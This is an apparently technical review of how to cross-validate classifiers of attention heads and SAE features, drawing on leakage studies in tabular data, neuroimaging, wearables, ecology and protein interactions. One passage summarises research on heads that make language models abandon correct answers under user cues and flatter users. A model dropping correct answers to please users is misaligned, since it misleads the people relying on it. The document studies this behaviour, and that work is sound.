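In the 12-layer example, each layer's probability differs from 1/2 by 1/3, so the variance between layers is 1/9. The total variance is 1/4, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.44 and a design effect of 5.9. The effective sample size is therefore about 24 heads. The typical error in the estimated share of positive heads rises from four percentage points to ten. Adding heads to each layer would hardly help, because with this much clustering, the effective sample size for 12 layers cannot exceed 27.

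The relevant correlation is in the quantity the researcher averages. For accuracy, that is the correlation between the classifier's errors on heads in the same layer. Under the random split, the classifier is right for 83% of the heads in every layer, so its errors don't cluster by layer and the score looks precise as well as high. In each new layer, its accuracy is either 83% or 17%, so the errors cluster strongly. Error bars from the random split are therefore too narrow for a claim about new layers.

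Real labels can be much less clustered. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has between zero and six heads per layer, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.05 and an effective sample size of about 96. By the formula for explained variation, sharing a layer would account for less than 2% of the variation in circuit membership. This estimate is rough because the model has only twelve layers, and the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2. Head roles probably cluster more, since a rule based only on layer was right for about 61% of the labelled heads in GPT-2 small.

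### Measurements on tabular data

No published study appears to have compared random and blocked splits for classifiers of attention heads or SAE features. Researchers in other fields have measured how much leakage inflates scores. Their figures are a rough guide to which mistakes are worth worrying about, but not to how large the effects would be for heads or features.

In the broadest comparison, *Which Leakage Types Matter*, Roth ran analyses with and without deliberate mistakes on 2,047 tabular datasets. Fitting a preprocessing step, such as scaling, to all the data raised the AUC by at most 0.005. Reporting the best test score from ten model configurations raised it by 0.040 on average, with increases in 92% of the datasets.

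The median dataset had about 1,900 rows, far more than the number of heads in GPT-2 small. Roth also repeated some of the tests on smaller samples:

| Mistake | Rise in AUC, 100 rows | Rise in AUC, 200 rows | Rise in AUC, 2,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling all the data together | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Choosing a model by its test score | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| Copying rows of the rarer class before splitting | 0.212 | 0.177 | 0.069 |

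Some of the gain from choosing a model is real, because some models are better than others. Roth attributes most of the gain in large datasets to these differences.

The effect of duplicates depended on the learning algorithm. Roth copied test rows into the training data and divided the average rise in AUC by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplication, this ratio was 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.90 for random forests, 1.01 for nearest-neighbour classifiers and 1.11 for decision trees. With 30% duplication, the AUC of decision trees rose by 0.064 more than that of logistic regression. Duplicates can therefore make a flexible model look better than a simple one only because it memorises more. Mechanistic Validity proposes a logistic regression and a decision tree, and a comparison of the two could favour the tree for the same reason if some test heads had near-copies in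 the training set.

Roth's evidence on grouped data comes from only one dataset, of clicks on adverts, where mixing records of the same advert between training and test sets raised the AUC by about 0.01. For data ordered in time, Roth compared random folds with splits that train on the past and test on the future, using training sets of the same size. Random folds gave an AUC that was 0.023 higher on average across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, but the AUC rose in only 57% of them. In 92 currency datasets, where Roth expected no usable time structure, the average difference was −0.006.

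Error bars can be too narrow even when the rows are unrelated. Researchers often calculate a 95% interval by dividing the spread of the scores from five cross-validation folds by √5, which treats the scores as independent. But the folds share most of their training data, and Roth found that these intervals contained the AUC from a separate large test set only 55% of the time. Without the division by √5, coverage rose to about 87%. Coverage could be even lower when heads share layers.

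### Relatives and repeated people in brain scans

Family members are a closer parallel to heads in a layer. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted age, attention problems and reasoning test scores from the strength of connections between brain regions. They used four datasets of children and young people, and measured performance by the correlation r between predicted and true values.

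| Mistake | Change in r |
|---|---|
| Selecting connections on training and test data together | +0.03 to +0.52 |
| Entering 20% of participants twice | +0.04 to +0.29 |
| Splitting pairs of twins, in a sample made up of twins | +0.02 to +0.04 |
| Splitting families, in the full datasets | 0.00 to +0.02 |
| Correcting for scanning site on all the data | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Removing the effect of covariates on all the data | −0.09 to 0.00 |

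Splitting families between the training and test sets had little effect on scores in the full datasets, partly because about three-quarters of the participants had no relative in them. The effect was larger among twins but still modest. Each twin had only one relative in the data, whereas an attention head in GPT-2 small has 11 others in its layer, so the twin result is an imperfect guide to how much dependence could inflate the score of a classifier of heads.

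Leakage raised scores most for outcomes that were hard to predict without it. In one dataset, the correlation for attention problems rose from 0.01 to 0.48 when Rosenblatt and colleagues selected brain connections using all the data, including the test data. For age, which brain connections predict well, the same mistake raised the correlation by only 0.03. If weights turn out to be poor predictors of a head's function, a component classifier would be more vulnerable to this inflation.

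Feature selection had much smaller effects in Roth's study, probably because most tabular datasets have few candidate inputs, whereas the brain scans had nearly 36,000 possible connections between 268 regions. The average rise in AUC was 0.001 in typical datasets and 0.018 in those with more than one input for every ten rows. A dataset of 144 heads would exceed that ratio with 15 candidate statistics.

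Results varied widely in small samples. With 100 participants, splitting families changed the correlation for reasoning scores in one dataset by −0.34 to +0.25. With 400 participants the range was −0.12 to +0.13, and taking the median of ten repetitions narrowed it to −0.02 to +0.04. A single comparison of a random and a blocked split on 144 heads could therefore easily give a difference with the wrong sign.

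Leakage can also change what a model learns while barely changing its score. Splitting families hardly affected performance in the full datasets, but the coefficients of the leaky and clean models correlated at 0.79 to 0.94. This matters if researchers use the coefficients to explain which properties of a head determine its function.

### Many recordings of the same person

The gap can be much larger when each group contributes many items. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained random forests to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensors. They had 10,299 records from 30 people, an average of 343 each.

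Splitting the records at random gave an error rate of about 2%, however many people were included. Keeping each person's records together gave an error rate of 27% with two people, which fell to between 7% and 9% with 30. Leakage explains only part of the 25-point gap with two people, because the classifier was then trained on one person's records, which have very little variety. This shortage of people didn't show up under the random split, where the error rate was about the same with two people as with 30.

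Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and healthy people whose records combined an effect of the disease, an effect specific to the person and variation between records. This let them measure the true error on newly simulated people. Keeping each person's records together when splitting the data gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting records at random gave one that was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise.

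In a review of 62 published papers on clinical predictions from wearable devices or smartphones, 28 used random splits of the records. Among the papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for random splits and 13.0% for splits by person. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups of papers studied different problems.

The gap between two splits may overstate how much dependence inflates a score. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little argues that removing a whole person from the training set can also remove part of the pattern the classifier needs to learn. Some of the higher error would then come from a poorer training set. Saeb and colleagues' simulation suggests this isn't the full explanation, because its true error was close to the estimate from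 splitting by person. However, Little points out that they built the simulation around the effect they wanted to show.

### Choosing the wrong model

Inflation can raise some models' scores more than others and so change which model looks best. Rabinowicz and Rosset predicted how much shoppers spent on each purchase, training on all the purchases of 100 customers and testing on 900 other customers. A model that used only the product category predicted best for new customers, and it also had the best corrected score. Under ordinary cross-validation, a model that added personal details such as age and gender scored better. These details are the same for all of a customer's purchases, so they may have helped the model recognise customers, much as weight norms could help a classifier recognise layers.

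Yuval and Rosset ran a simulation of about the same size as a study of GPT-2 small's heads. Each dataset had 110 observations of ten entities over five days, and the task was to make predictions for new entities on new days. When they scored three models on how well the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes, ordinary cross-validation ranked the models in exactly the reverse of the correct order, while the corrected score ranked them correctly.

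The correction also works fairly well for neural networks. Yuval and Rosset trained one to detect smiles in about 2,000 photographs of 100 celebrities and tested it on 900 others. Their correction removed most of the bias in ordinary cross-validation. They estimated the correction by fitting a model of the shared effects, simulating new labels from it many times, and measuring how closely the classifier's predictions followed those labels. They approximated the retraining at each step to save computation, which tends to make the correction too small.

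This method would be harder to apply to attention heads. It assumes that new groups come from the same distribution as the old ones, but weights and roles change with depth. Twelve layers also provide little data for estimating how much layers vary. For a claim about new networks, the shared effect is the same for every head in a network, so a researcher with heads from only one network can't estimate how much this effect varies and therefore can't correct the score for it.

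## What does blocked cross-validation correct, and when does it mislead?

A researcher can change the split instead of correcting the score from a random one. Blocked cross-validation holds out whole groups of related items, so a test item has fewer close relatives in the training set. Ecologists have studied the method closely because their observations are rarely independent. For example, nearby sites have similar soils and climates, and related species have similar bodies. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) reviewed the method and tested it on simulated and real data in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*.

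### Four kinds of structure

Roberts and colleagues distinguish four kinds of dependence. The table gives an example of each and a possible parallel in neural networks, though the parallels are only analogies.

| Structure | Example from ecology | What to hold out together | Possible parallel in networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Lizards on neighbouring islands | Neighbouring areas | Components in neighbouring layers |
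| Time | Antelope numbers in successive years | Periods of time | Checkpoints (copies of one network saved during training) |
| Groups | Hyenas that move together | Whole groups | Query heads that share key and value weights, or labels from one task |
| Descent | Related genotypes of a tree | Branches of the family tree | Models fine-tuned from one base model |

Layers are only loosely analogous to space, because a head can read what another head wrote many layers earlier. The analogy between fine-tuning and evolutionary descent is closer, because two models fine-tuned from the same base inherit its weights and then diverge, much like two species with a common ancestor.

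### Why modelling the correlation is not enough

Dependence causes two problems. One is that residuals, the differences between observed values and the model's predictions, are correlated. If a model misses something that neighbouring items share, it makes similar errors on all of them, so confidence intervals that assume independent errors are too narrow.

The other problem is overfitting to the structure. Roberts and colleagues imagine a lizard that spread gradually through a chain of islands from a single source. Climate also varies along the chain, so a model could use climate to predict where the lizard lives even if climate had no effect on its range. The model would do well on these islands and could fail completely on others.

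Statisticians usually handle correlated residuals by adding the shared effects to the model, like the layer effect b_i in the equation for grouped data above. This does not prevent overfitting, because another input can absorb the shared effect. For example, if a classifier used the OV norm as a stand-in for depth to pick out name movers, its errors might show no correlation within layers, so a researcher who checked only the residuals could miss the problem. A random split would not reveal it either, since the norm also rises with depth among the test heads.

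A study of 43 female elk in Canada shows that random cross-validation can be too optimistic even when the model includes effects shared by observations of the same animal. Roberts and colleagues built a model that predicted which places the elk used, based on environmental features and a separate term for each animal. The model seemed to perform outstandingly when they split the recorded positions at random, but its performance was lower and varied much more between folds when they held out whole animals.

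When they also kept elk with overlapping home ranges in the same fold, performance did not fall further. This suggests that holding out individual animals was enough. Researchers with other data can make the same comparison between finer and coarser blocks, although with few blocks a small difference could be due to chance.

### Is the blocked score closer to the truth?

A lower score from blocked cross-validation is not necessarily more accurate. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that few earlier studies had shown blocked estimates to be closer to the true error. Their elk study does not show this either, because it did not test the model on a separate sample of new animals. Their best evidence comes from two simulations in which they knew the true error.

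One simulation used 100 landscapes of 50 × 50 cells, in which the abundance of a species depended on four environmental variables. A random forest was trained on each landscape, and its true error was measured on the other 99. Random splits gave error estimates that were much too low. Holding out blocks of neighbouring cells gave much more accurate estimates, as did leave-one-out cross-validation with a buffer, which removes the training cells around each test cell.

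The blocks had to be substantially larger than the range of the correlation, which is the distance at which cells stop resembling each other. This range was about ten cells. Cells near the edge of a block still have close neighbours in the training set, and even in a 20 × 20 block surrounded by training data, no cell is more than ten cells from the nearest training cell. A buffer as wide as the range was enough because it keeps every test cell at least that far from the training data.

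The other simulation tested model selection. Roberts and colleagues generated the body mass of 50 imaginary species from a quadratic function of latitude, plus errors that were similar in related species. They then tried to recover the function from eight candidates of increasing complexity. They picked the right one in 60% of simulations when they used a regression that modelled relatedness, more often than with any other method. With ordinary regression, random cross-validation or leave-one-out without a buffer, they picked it in only 12–18% of simulations and often picked a function that was too complex.

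However, the regression that modelled relatedness still underestimated the error. Blocking by relatedness gave better estimates and performed well at choosing the function, but it overestimated the error with five folds or with the widest buffer in leave-one-out.

A drop in a blocked score can reflect a harder task as well as the removal of leakage. Roberts and colleagues used a random forest to predict where Douglas fir grows in western North America. The model's residuals were essentially uncorrelated beyond about 220 km, but its AUC kept falling well beyond that distance as the test sites were moved further from the training sites. They think the most likely reason is that competition, disease and local adaptation differ between regions, so patterns the model had learned in one region did not hold in another.

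### How to choose the blocks

Roberts and colleagues recommend a procedure that amounts to the following steps:

1. **Measure the dependence.** For space or time, plot how much pairs of observations differ against the distance between them. The distance at which the curve levels off is the range of the correlation. For groups, estimate how much of the variation lies at each level. Use the raw data, because an overfitted model can hide the correlation in its residuals.
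2. **Decide what the model will predict.** This determines which kind of group to hold out.
3. **Set the block size.** Make blocks at least as large as the range of the correlation. For nested groups, block at the level with the most variation or above it.
4. **Assign the blocks to folds.** Giving each block its own fold leaves the most data for training but requires the most models. If several blocks have to share a fold, choose blocks with different input values.
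5. **Add a buffer if needed.** Remove training items that are within the range of the correlation from a test item.
6. **Check the coverage.** Make sure that the training data in each fold still include inputs like those of the test items.

Schratz, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *mlr3spatiotempcv*, illustrate the second step with a researcher who identifies crops from satellite images and has many labelled pixels from each field. The researcher should hold out whole fields if the goal is to label new fields in the same area, or whole sub-regions if the goal is to label fields in a neighbouring area.

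The last step matters because new groups do not always have unfamiliar inputs. Roberts and colleagues therefore treat blocking by structure and blocking by input values as separate choices. The table shows which kind of prediction each combination tests.

| | Groups split at random | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|
| **Input values split at random** | Known groups, familiar inputs | New groups, familiar inputs |
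| **Ranges of input values held out** | Known groups, unfamiliar inputs | New groups, unfamiliar inputs |

If the groups are networks, a new network with weight norms similar to those in the training set belongs in the top right cell, and a much larger network with norms outside the training range belongs in the bottom right.

It can be hard to hold out a group without also holding out a range of inputs or labels. If a researcher holds out layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 small, the classifier never sees a name mover in training and will mislabel all 13, however clearly their weights reflect their role. The score would then greatly underestimate how well the classifier can fill in a few missing labels.

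### The dispute over maps

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue against any use of blocking to assess a map's accuracy. A map's accuracy is an average over all its cells, including those close to training sites. Selecting test cells at random makes the estimate of this average unbiased, even if neighbouring cells are alike. Blocking leaves out the test sites that are usually easiest to predict, those close to training sites.

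They also argue that blocking has two conflicting aims, which are to keep test sites far from training sites and to avoid testing the model in conditions it has never seen. They see no proper solution to this conflict.

They tested their argument on a map of forest biomass in the Amazon, treating the map's values as the truth. They drew 500 samples of 500 training cells in each of three ways (evenly spaced, at random and in clusters) and trained a random forest on each sample. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the evenly spaced and random samples but underestimated the error for the clustered ones. Blocked cross-validation overestimated the error, and leave-one-out with a buffer of 350 km overestimated it severely for all three kinds of sample.

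The size of the buffer helps explain this result. The map covers about 1.5 million square kilometres, so with 500 random training cells, an average cell is only about 28 km from the nearest training cell. With the buffer, predictions were therefore tested over distances more than ten times as long as the map normally required. The buffer also removed up to a quarter of the map from the training area each time.

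The results of Wadoux and colleagues are compatible with the landscape simulation by Roberts and colleagues because the two teams defined the true error differently. Roberts and colleagues measured it on new landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the same map the training cells came from. Each team found that the method suited to its target population worked better.

Meyer and Pebesma reply that the data behind global maps are almost never a random sample (*Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, 2022). Most come from Europe and North America, and even there they cluster around heavily studied areas. With such data, the choice of split can greatly change the estimated performance. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer cite a global map of nematode worms for which the estimated share of variation explained was 46% with random cross-validation and 19% with spatial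 cross-validation (*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, 2026).

Both sides agree that a random sample of the target population is best when researchers can get one. This is often easier for networks than for landscapes, because a researcher can list every head and intervene on any of them. To test a classifier on a new network, the researcher could label 100 randomly chosen heads by patching. If the classifier's true accuracy on that network is 80%, the estimate from this sample would typically be off by about four percentage points. The estimate would apply only to that network, not to new networks in general.

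### Matching the distances

Meyer and Pebesma argue that if a random sample is not available, the test predictions should resemble the predictions the model will make in use. *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation* (Milà, Mateu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method based on this idea. The method chooses the training data for each test point so that the distances from test points to their nearest training points match the distances from places on the map to their nearest training points.

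Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a faster version that uses folds. It first checks whether the training points are closer to each other than the places on the map are to the training points. If they are not, it uses random folds. Otherwise, it groups the training points into clusters in many different ways, combines the clusters into folds, and keeps the arrangement with the smallest value of

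W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_pred(r)| dr

G_cv(r) is the share of test points with a training point within distance r, and G_pred(r) is the share of map locations with one. W is zero if the two sets of distances have the same distribution.

The original method matched distances only up to the estimated range of the correlation. In their preprint *kNNDM*, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues say they match all distances because the range is hard to estimate reliably. Estimating it would be even harder in a network with 12 layers.

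Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the faster version on a simulated map of Spain and Portugal with 100 training points, arranged in patterns from strongly regular to strongly clustered. It gave fairly reliable error estimates for every pattern. Random folds failed when the points were clustered, and spatial folds usually overestimated the error. Estimates were less accurate when W was larger, and W accounted for 60–73% of the variation in their accuracy. With 4,000 clustered points, the faster version took 1.2 minutes instead of 4.8 days.

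Matching works only if the training data contain distances as long as those over which the model will predict. Suppose, by analogy, that a researcher has labelled layers 0 to 5 of a network and wants to label layers 6 to 11, which are one to six layers from the nearest training layer. If the researcher holds out one labelled layer at a time, every test layer is one layer from the training data, and W is 2.5 layers. Holding out half the labelled layers at a time gives distances of one to three layers and reduces W to 1.5. Distances of four to six layers are still missing, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model will label layers 9 to 11.

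Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they repeated the Amazon experiment with additional sampling patterns. Distance matching estimated the error reliably when the training cells were spread at random, missed some areas or formed clusters. But when the whole target area lay outside the training region, both distance matching and blocking underestimated the error. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend reporting the score only for the "area of applicability", where the inputs are similar enough to the training data. In their experiment, the estimates were closer to the true error within this area.

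Other corrections for clustered samples have had mixed results. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, tried weighting test points by how densely their surroundings had been sampled, and also tried a geostatistical model. Linnenbrink and colleagues (2024) reported that both methods considerably over- or underestimated accuracy for some sampling patterns.

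### A check against another period

Blocked estimates are more convincing when researchers compare them with results on separate data. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, did this for a small flowering plant in Norway and Sweden. They trained models on records from 2003 to 2018 and tested them on records from 1994 to 2002, using the earlier period for testing because most of the records were recent. For four learning algorithms with 120 settings each, they compared the AUC from cross-validation with the AUC on the test period.

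| Cross-validation method | Average gap in AUC | Rank correlation between the two AUCs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.112 | −0.01 |
| Blocks of 200 km | 0.072 | 0.04 |
| Blocks of 422 km | 0.029 | 0.49 |
| Blocks of 600 km | 0.038 | −0.33 |
| Groups of similar environments | 0.014 | 0.41 |

The 422 km blocks matched the estimated range of correlation in the environmental data. Smaller blocks left a larger gap. Blocks of 600 km had a fairly small gap but tended to rank the settings in the wrong order, with a negative correlation for all four algorithms. So a blocked score can be about right on average and still lead a researcher to choose a worse model.

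The average correlations also hide large differences between algorithms. For random cross-validation, the correlation was 0.85 for gradient boosting but about −0.4 to −0.5 for two related algorithms. The study covers one species, and the test records come from the same two countries as the training records, so it is better evidence about new periods than about new places. Testing in the same countries may be why grouping by environment did so well. Roberts and colleagues found that this kind of grouping can leave the score too optimistic because sites with different environments can still be neighbours.

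### Few blocks and less training data

Blocking also reduces the amount of training data. If a researcher holds out a middle layer of GPT-2 small and excludes two more layers on each side as a buffer, only 84 of the 144 heads remain for training. Roberts and colleagues point out that if the correlation extends over more than half the range of the data (six layers in GPT-2 small), no arrangement of blocks can make the training and test sets independent.

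Having few blocks makes the score imprecise, and some blocks may contain only one class. At least one layer of GPT-2 small has no heads in the IOI circuit, so the AUC for that layer is undefined. Pooling the predictions from all layers avoids this but can push the score below chance, as in the 12-layer example above.

Roberts and colleagues think a slightly pessimistic score is worth accepting to avoid false confidence. They also note that researchers usually retrain the final model on all the data, so it should do somewhat better than the blocked score suggests. But a pessimistic score can also lead a researcher to reject a useful component classifier, and they will then have to go on labelling heads by intervention.

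How much this matters depends on whether the researcher wants to predict labels or explain them. The criticism by Wadoux and colleagues concerns the accuracy of predictions over a known area. Linnenbrink and colleagues also limit their 2026 recommendations to prediction, and suggest that models meant for explanation probably need tests that force extrapolation. Roberts and colleagues likewise recommend blocking when the aim is to identify causes. So even where a random split is a fair test of filling in missing labels, it may be a poor test of whether the weight statistics reflect what the heads do.

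## Which split supports which claim about components?

A researcher can choose a split by asking what the new components will share with the labelled ones, then removing every other link between the training and test sets. The table does this for eight claims. The last column gives the number of independent groups in GPT-2 small, a number that limits how precise the score can be.

| The classifier works on | Hold out | Training and test items still share | Groups in GPT-2 small |
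|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled heads in partly labelled layers | Random heads within each layer | Layer, network, task, labelling procedure | 144 heads at most |
| Query heads with new key and value weights | Whole key-value groups | Usually layer; network, task, labelling procedure | 144, because no heads share these weights |
| Unlabelled layers | Whole layers, with a buffer if needed | Network, task, labelling procedure | 12 layers at most |
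| SAE features unlike the labelled ones | Clusters of similar features | Network, labelling procedure, often the dictionary | Depends on the dictionary |
| New tasks in this network | Whole tasks | Heads, network, labelling procedure | About 10 in Khadka's data |
| Unlabelled heads on new tasks | Heads and tasks together | Network, labelling procedure | About 10 tasks and 144 heads |
| Retrained copies of the network | Whole training runs | Architecture, training data, task, labelling procedure | 1 |
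| Other model families | Whole families | Task, labelling procedure, often some training text | 1 |

A split lower in the table is not always a stricter test. For example, holding out tasks leaves every head in the training set, so a good score on new tasks is not evidence that the classifier works on unlabelled heads.

### Heads in the same network

To test how well a classifier fills in missing labels, a researcher should hold out the same share of heads from every layer. In GPT-2 small, six folds that each hold out two heads per layer give test sets of 24 heads and leave ten training heads in every layer. This split suits a network with only a few missing labels. If half the heads in each layer lack labels, the researcher should hold out half, because labels are easier to predict with ten labelled heads in the layer than with six.

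In models with grouped-query attention, query heads that share key and value weights should stay in the same fold. Each layer of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has two such groups of seven heads. Holding out one group leaves the layer's other seven heads in the training set, while holding out both removes the whole layer from training and tests a different claim.

For a claim about unlabelled layers, the buffer should depend on where those layers are. If an unlabelled layer is between two labelled ones, the test needs no buffer, since the classifier can train on the layers on either side. If the nearest labelled layer is two layers away, the researcher should also remove the layers next to each test layer from the training set. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 108 training heads when the test layer is in the middle and 120 when it is the first or last.

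A buffer between training and test heads may not make activity-based descriptions independent. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) used a linear model to predict the key vectors of heads in Llama-3.1 8B from those of five well-chosen heads, and explained 76% of the variation on average. The best predictors could come from the same layer or from other layers. This result is about activations, not labels, so it doesn't show how much a classifier would gain from the dependence.

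### Ranking items within a layer

A researcher can also remove depth from the score itself by comparing only items from the same layer. Yang and Song (2026) did this in *Before Attention Sinks Form* when predicting attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention even when they are unimportant for the prediction. They studied sinks at the first token and counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads gave that token more than 30% of their attention on average.

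Sinks often form at a characteristic depth, so a classifier could predict them by recognising the layer. Yang and Song therefore used only combinations of model and layer in which the sink would form soon for some prompts and later for others. Each item was a model's state at one layer while it processed one prompt. All items from a prompt stayed in the same fold.

They trained one logistic regression on statistics of current attention and another that also received spectral features, which summarise the singular values of the hidden states. They compared the two by average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve. With predictions pooled across all cells, adding the spectral features raised average precision from 0.857 to 0.913 for sinks that formed exactly one layer later, a gain of 0.056. The table compares pooled gains with gains from ranking items separately in each cell, with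 95% intervals in brackets.

| Sink forms within | Pooled gain | Average gain within cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.073 (0.036 to 0.113) | 0.107 (0.048 to 0.155) |
| 3 layers | 0.052 (0.021 to 0.085) | 0.053 (0.002 to 0.101) |
| 4 layers | 0.078 (0.034 to 0.122) | −0.021 (−0.037 to 0.029) |

The pooled scores suggest that the spectral features help at all three distances, but the scores within cells suggest this only for the first two. The pooled gain at four layers therefore seems to depend on comparisons between cells. Differences between the cells' average feature values can't fully explain that gain, because it remained when Yang and Song subtracted each cell's average.

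The same method would work for a component classifier, although their items were not heads. A researcher could calculate the AUC separately for each layer and average the results. This would be imprecise for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, because a layer with one circuit head gives only 11 comparisons and a layer with none has no AUC.

Yang and Song had a useful rule for when their grouped cross-validation couldn't keep both classes in every split. They reported the result as "non-estimable" instead of switching to a weaker test. With longer prompts, for example, 499 of 500 sinks in Qwen3 formed at the same layer, so there was almost no variation to predict.

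### Clusters of similar features

For SAE features, a researcher can link every pair whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.7, including pairs from different layers. Features joined by a chain of links form a cluster, and each cluster goes into one fold. But a chain can grow until one cluster contains a large part of the dictionary, because a feature may resemble its counterpart in the next layer, which may resemble a slightly different feature in the layer after that.

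A buffer avoids this problem. The researcher chooses the test features first, then removes every training feature whose similarity to any of them is above the threshold. Li and colleagues, for example, tested their explainer on 1,550 features from 31 layers with about 131,000 features each. Even if every test feature had 20 training features above the threshold, the buffer would remove less than 1% of the training features. The researcher would have to retrain the explainer once.

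The threshold should depend on the claim. An explainer meant for the last unlabelled features of a dictionary will have close relatives of those features in its training set, so a buffer would make its test too hard. A buffer is appropriate if the researcher wants to know how the explainer handles unfamiliar features. However, a buffer doesn't exclude groups of training features that are individually dissimilar to a test feature but can reproduce it in combination.

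### Whole tasks

Holding out a task means removing its labels for every wording. Twelve of Khadka's 19 behaviours are wordings of just three tasks, so the 19 provide only about ten groups, or fewer if some of the other seven are related.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) held out tasks when selecting heads. They studied cues that lead language models to abandon a correct answer in multiple-choice tests. The four cue types were a suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is B"), an invented earlier turn in which the model seemed to choose the wrong option, an irrelevant remark about that option, and an example earlier in the prompt that answered the same question wrongly.

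Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with its output on the same prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many correct answers this restored, then replaced the outputs of the top eight together. On held-out cases, this restored 69–92% of the correct answers in three models, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. But in Llama-3.1-8B they had already used a fifth of the held-out cases to select the heads.

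A stricter test left one cue type out when selecting heads. In the two models tested this way, the selected heads still restored 60–98% of the answers lost to the omitted cue type. This is good evidence that the cue types share heads within these networks. It doesn't show that a classifier could recognise such heads among unlabelled ones, because every head was available for selection. The claim is also limited to multiple-choice tests, since the same heads played only a modest role when models flattered users in free-form answers.

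Test items can share a question with the training items, as well as a task. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues added a direction to a base model's activations to make it follow cues, and tested this on 120 new items. Of these, 45 had the same question as an item used to calculate the direction. Keeping all versions of a question in one fold would have prevented this overlap.

How broadly to define a task depends on what new tasks will be like. If future tasks will often share heads with the labelled ones, as IOI and Colored Objects do, removing all tasks with overlapping circuits would make the test too hard. If the researcher wants to know whether the classifier works on unrelated tasks, overlap is a reason to group two tasks together.

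### New heads on new tasks

To hold out heads and tasks together, a researcher starts with a table that has one row per head and one column per task, then repeats the following steps:

```
divide the heads into groups and the tasks into groups
for each head group H:
    for each task group T:
        test  = cells with a head in H and a task in T
        train = cells with a head outside H and a task outside T
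        choose settings by repeating this split within train
        fit the classifier on train
        score it on test
```

The remaining cells share either a head or a task with the test cells, so the researcher leaves them out of training. For 144 heads and 19 behaviours, holding out 24 heads and one behaviour divides the 2,736 cells as follows:

| | Other 18 behaviours | Held-out behaviour |
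|---|---|---|
| **Other 120 heads** | 2,160 cells for training | 120 cells: known heads, new task |
| **Held-out 24 heads** | 432 cells: new heads, known tasks | 24 cells: new heads, new task |

The same trained classifier can be scored on all three held-out sets. If it does well on new tasks with known heads but poorly on new heads, it has probably memorised which heads are generally important. Holding out whole layers instead of random heads tests a claim about new layers and new tasks.

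The drawback is a small test set. Twenty-four cells may include only four or five circuit heads, so the researcher has to repeat the procedure for every combination of groups. With six groups of heads and ten groups of tasks, this takes 60 fits, plus those needed to choose settings.

### Classifiers of connections

Some classifiers label connections between components instead of single components. A connection has two members, and either may be in the training set as part of other connections. Biologists met this problem when predicting which proteins bind to each other. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, divided test pairs into three classes:

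- **C1:** both proteins appear in training pairs.
- **C2:** only one protein does.
- **C3:** neither does.

Seven prediction methods performed significantly differently on the three classes. Random cross-validation hid this because more than 99% of its test pairs were in C1. Park and Marcotte estimated that only 19.2% of all possible human protein pairs were in C1, compared with 49.2% in C2 and 31.6% in C3. They recommend reporting a separate score for each class, but accept random cross-validation if the researcher only cares about C1.

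The difference can be large. On Park and Marcotte's yeast data, a later method from *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* had an AUC of 0.82 under ordinary cross-validation and on C1, but 0.62 on C2 and 0.61 on C3. These figures are for proteins and can't be carried over to heads.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each head is in 132 of them. A random split of the pairs would therefore put almost every test pair in C1. To obtain the other classes, a researcher has to divide the heads before forming the pairs. Holding out 29 random heads gives, on average, about 6,050 pairs in C1, 3,080 in C2 and 375 in C3. The researcher trains on some of the C1 pairs and tests on the remaining C1 pairs and all of C2 and C3. *ColdDDI* (2026) uses this design for drug interactions, with 1,520 drugs available for training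 and 380 held out.

A classifier of connections could score well under a random split by memorising heads. One simple rule is to label a pair as connected if each of its heads appears in at least one circuit connection in the training set. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit can form at most 325 pairs, so the rule would find nearly every true connection and wrongly select at most about 3.5% of the other pairs, giving an AUC of about 0.98. On C3 its AUC would be 0.5, because neither head in a test pair appears in the training set.

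A classifier could not memorise heads if it learned only a cut-off for the overlap between two heads' weights, which Yamagiwa and colleagues measured. It could if it also received each head's own statistics, because these identify the head.

The claim determines which class matters. If one layer of GPT-2 small has no labels, all its heads' connections are in C2, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and are not connected to each other. With two unlabelled layers, the 144 pairs between them are in C3. On a new network, every pair is in C3. But a C3 score from one network is not enough to support a claim about new networks, because the training and test heads come from the same training run.

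When the two members of a pair are of different kinds, such as a protein and a drug, Park and Marcotte recommend four classes, because either member may be the one seen in training. The same four classes apply to connections between heads, where one head sends information and the other receives it, and to the four cells of the table of heads and tasks above.

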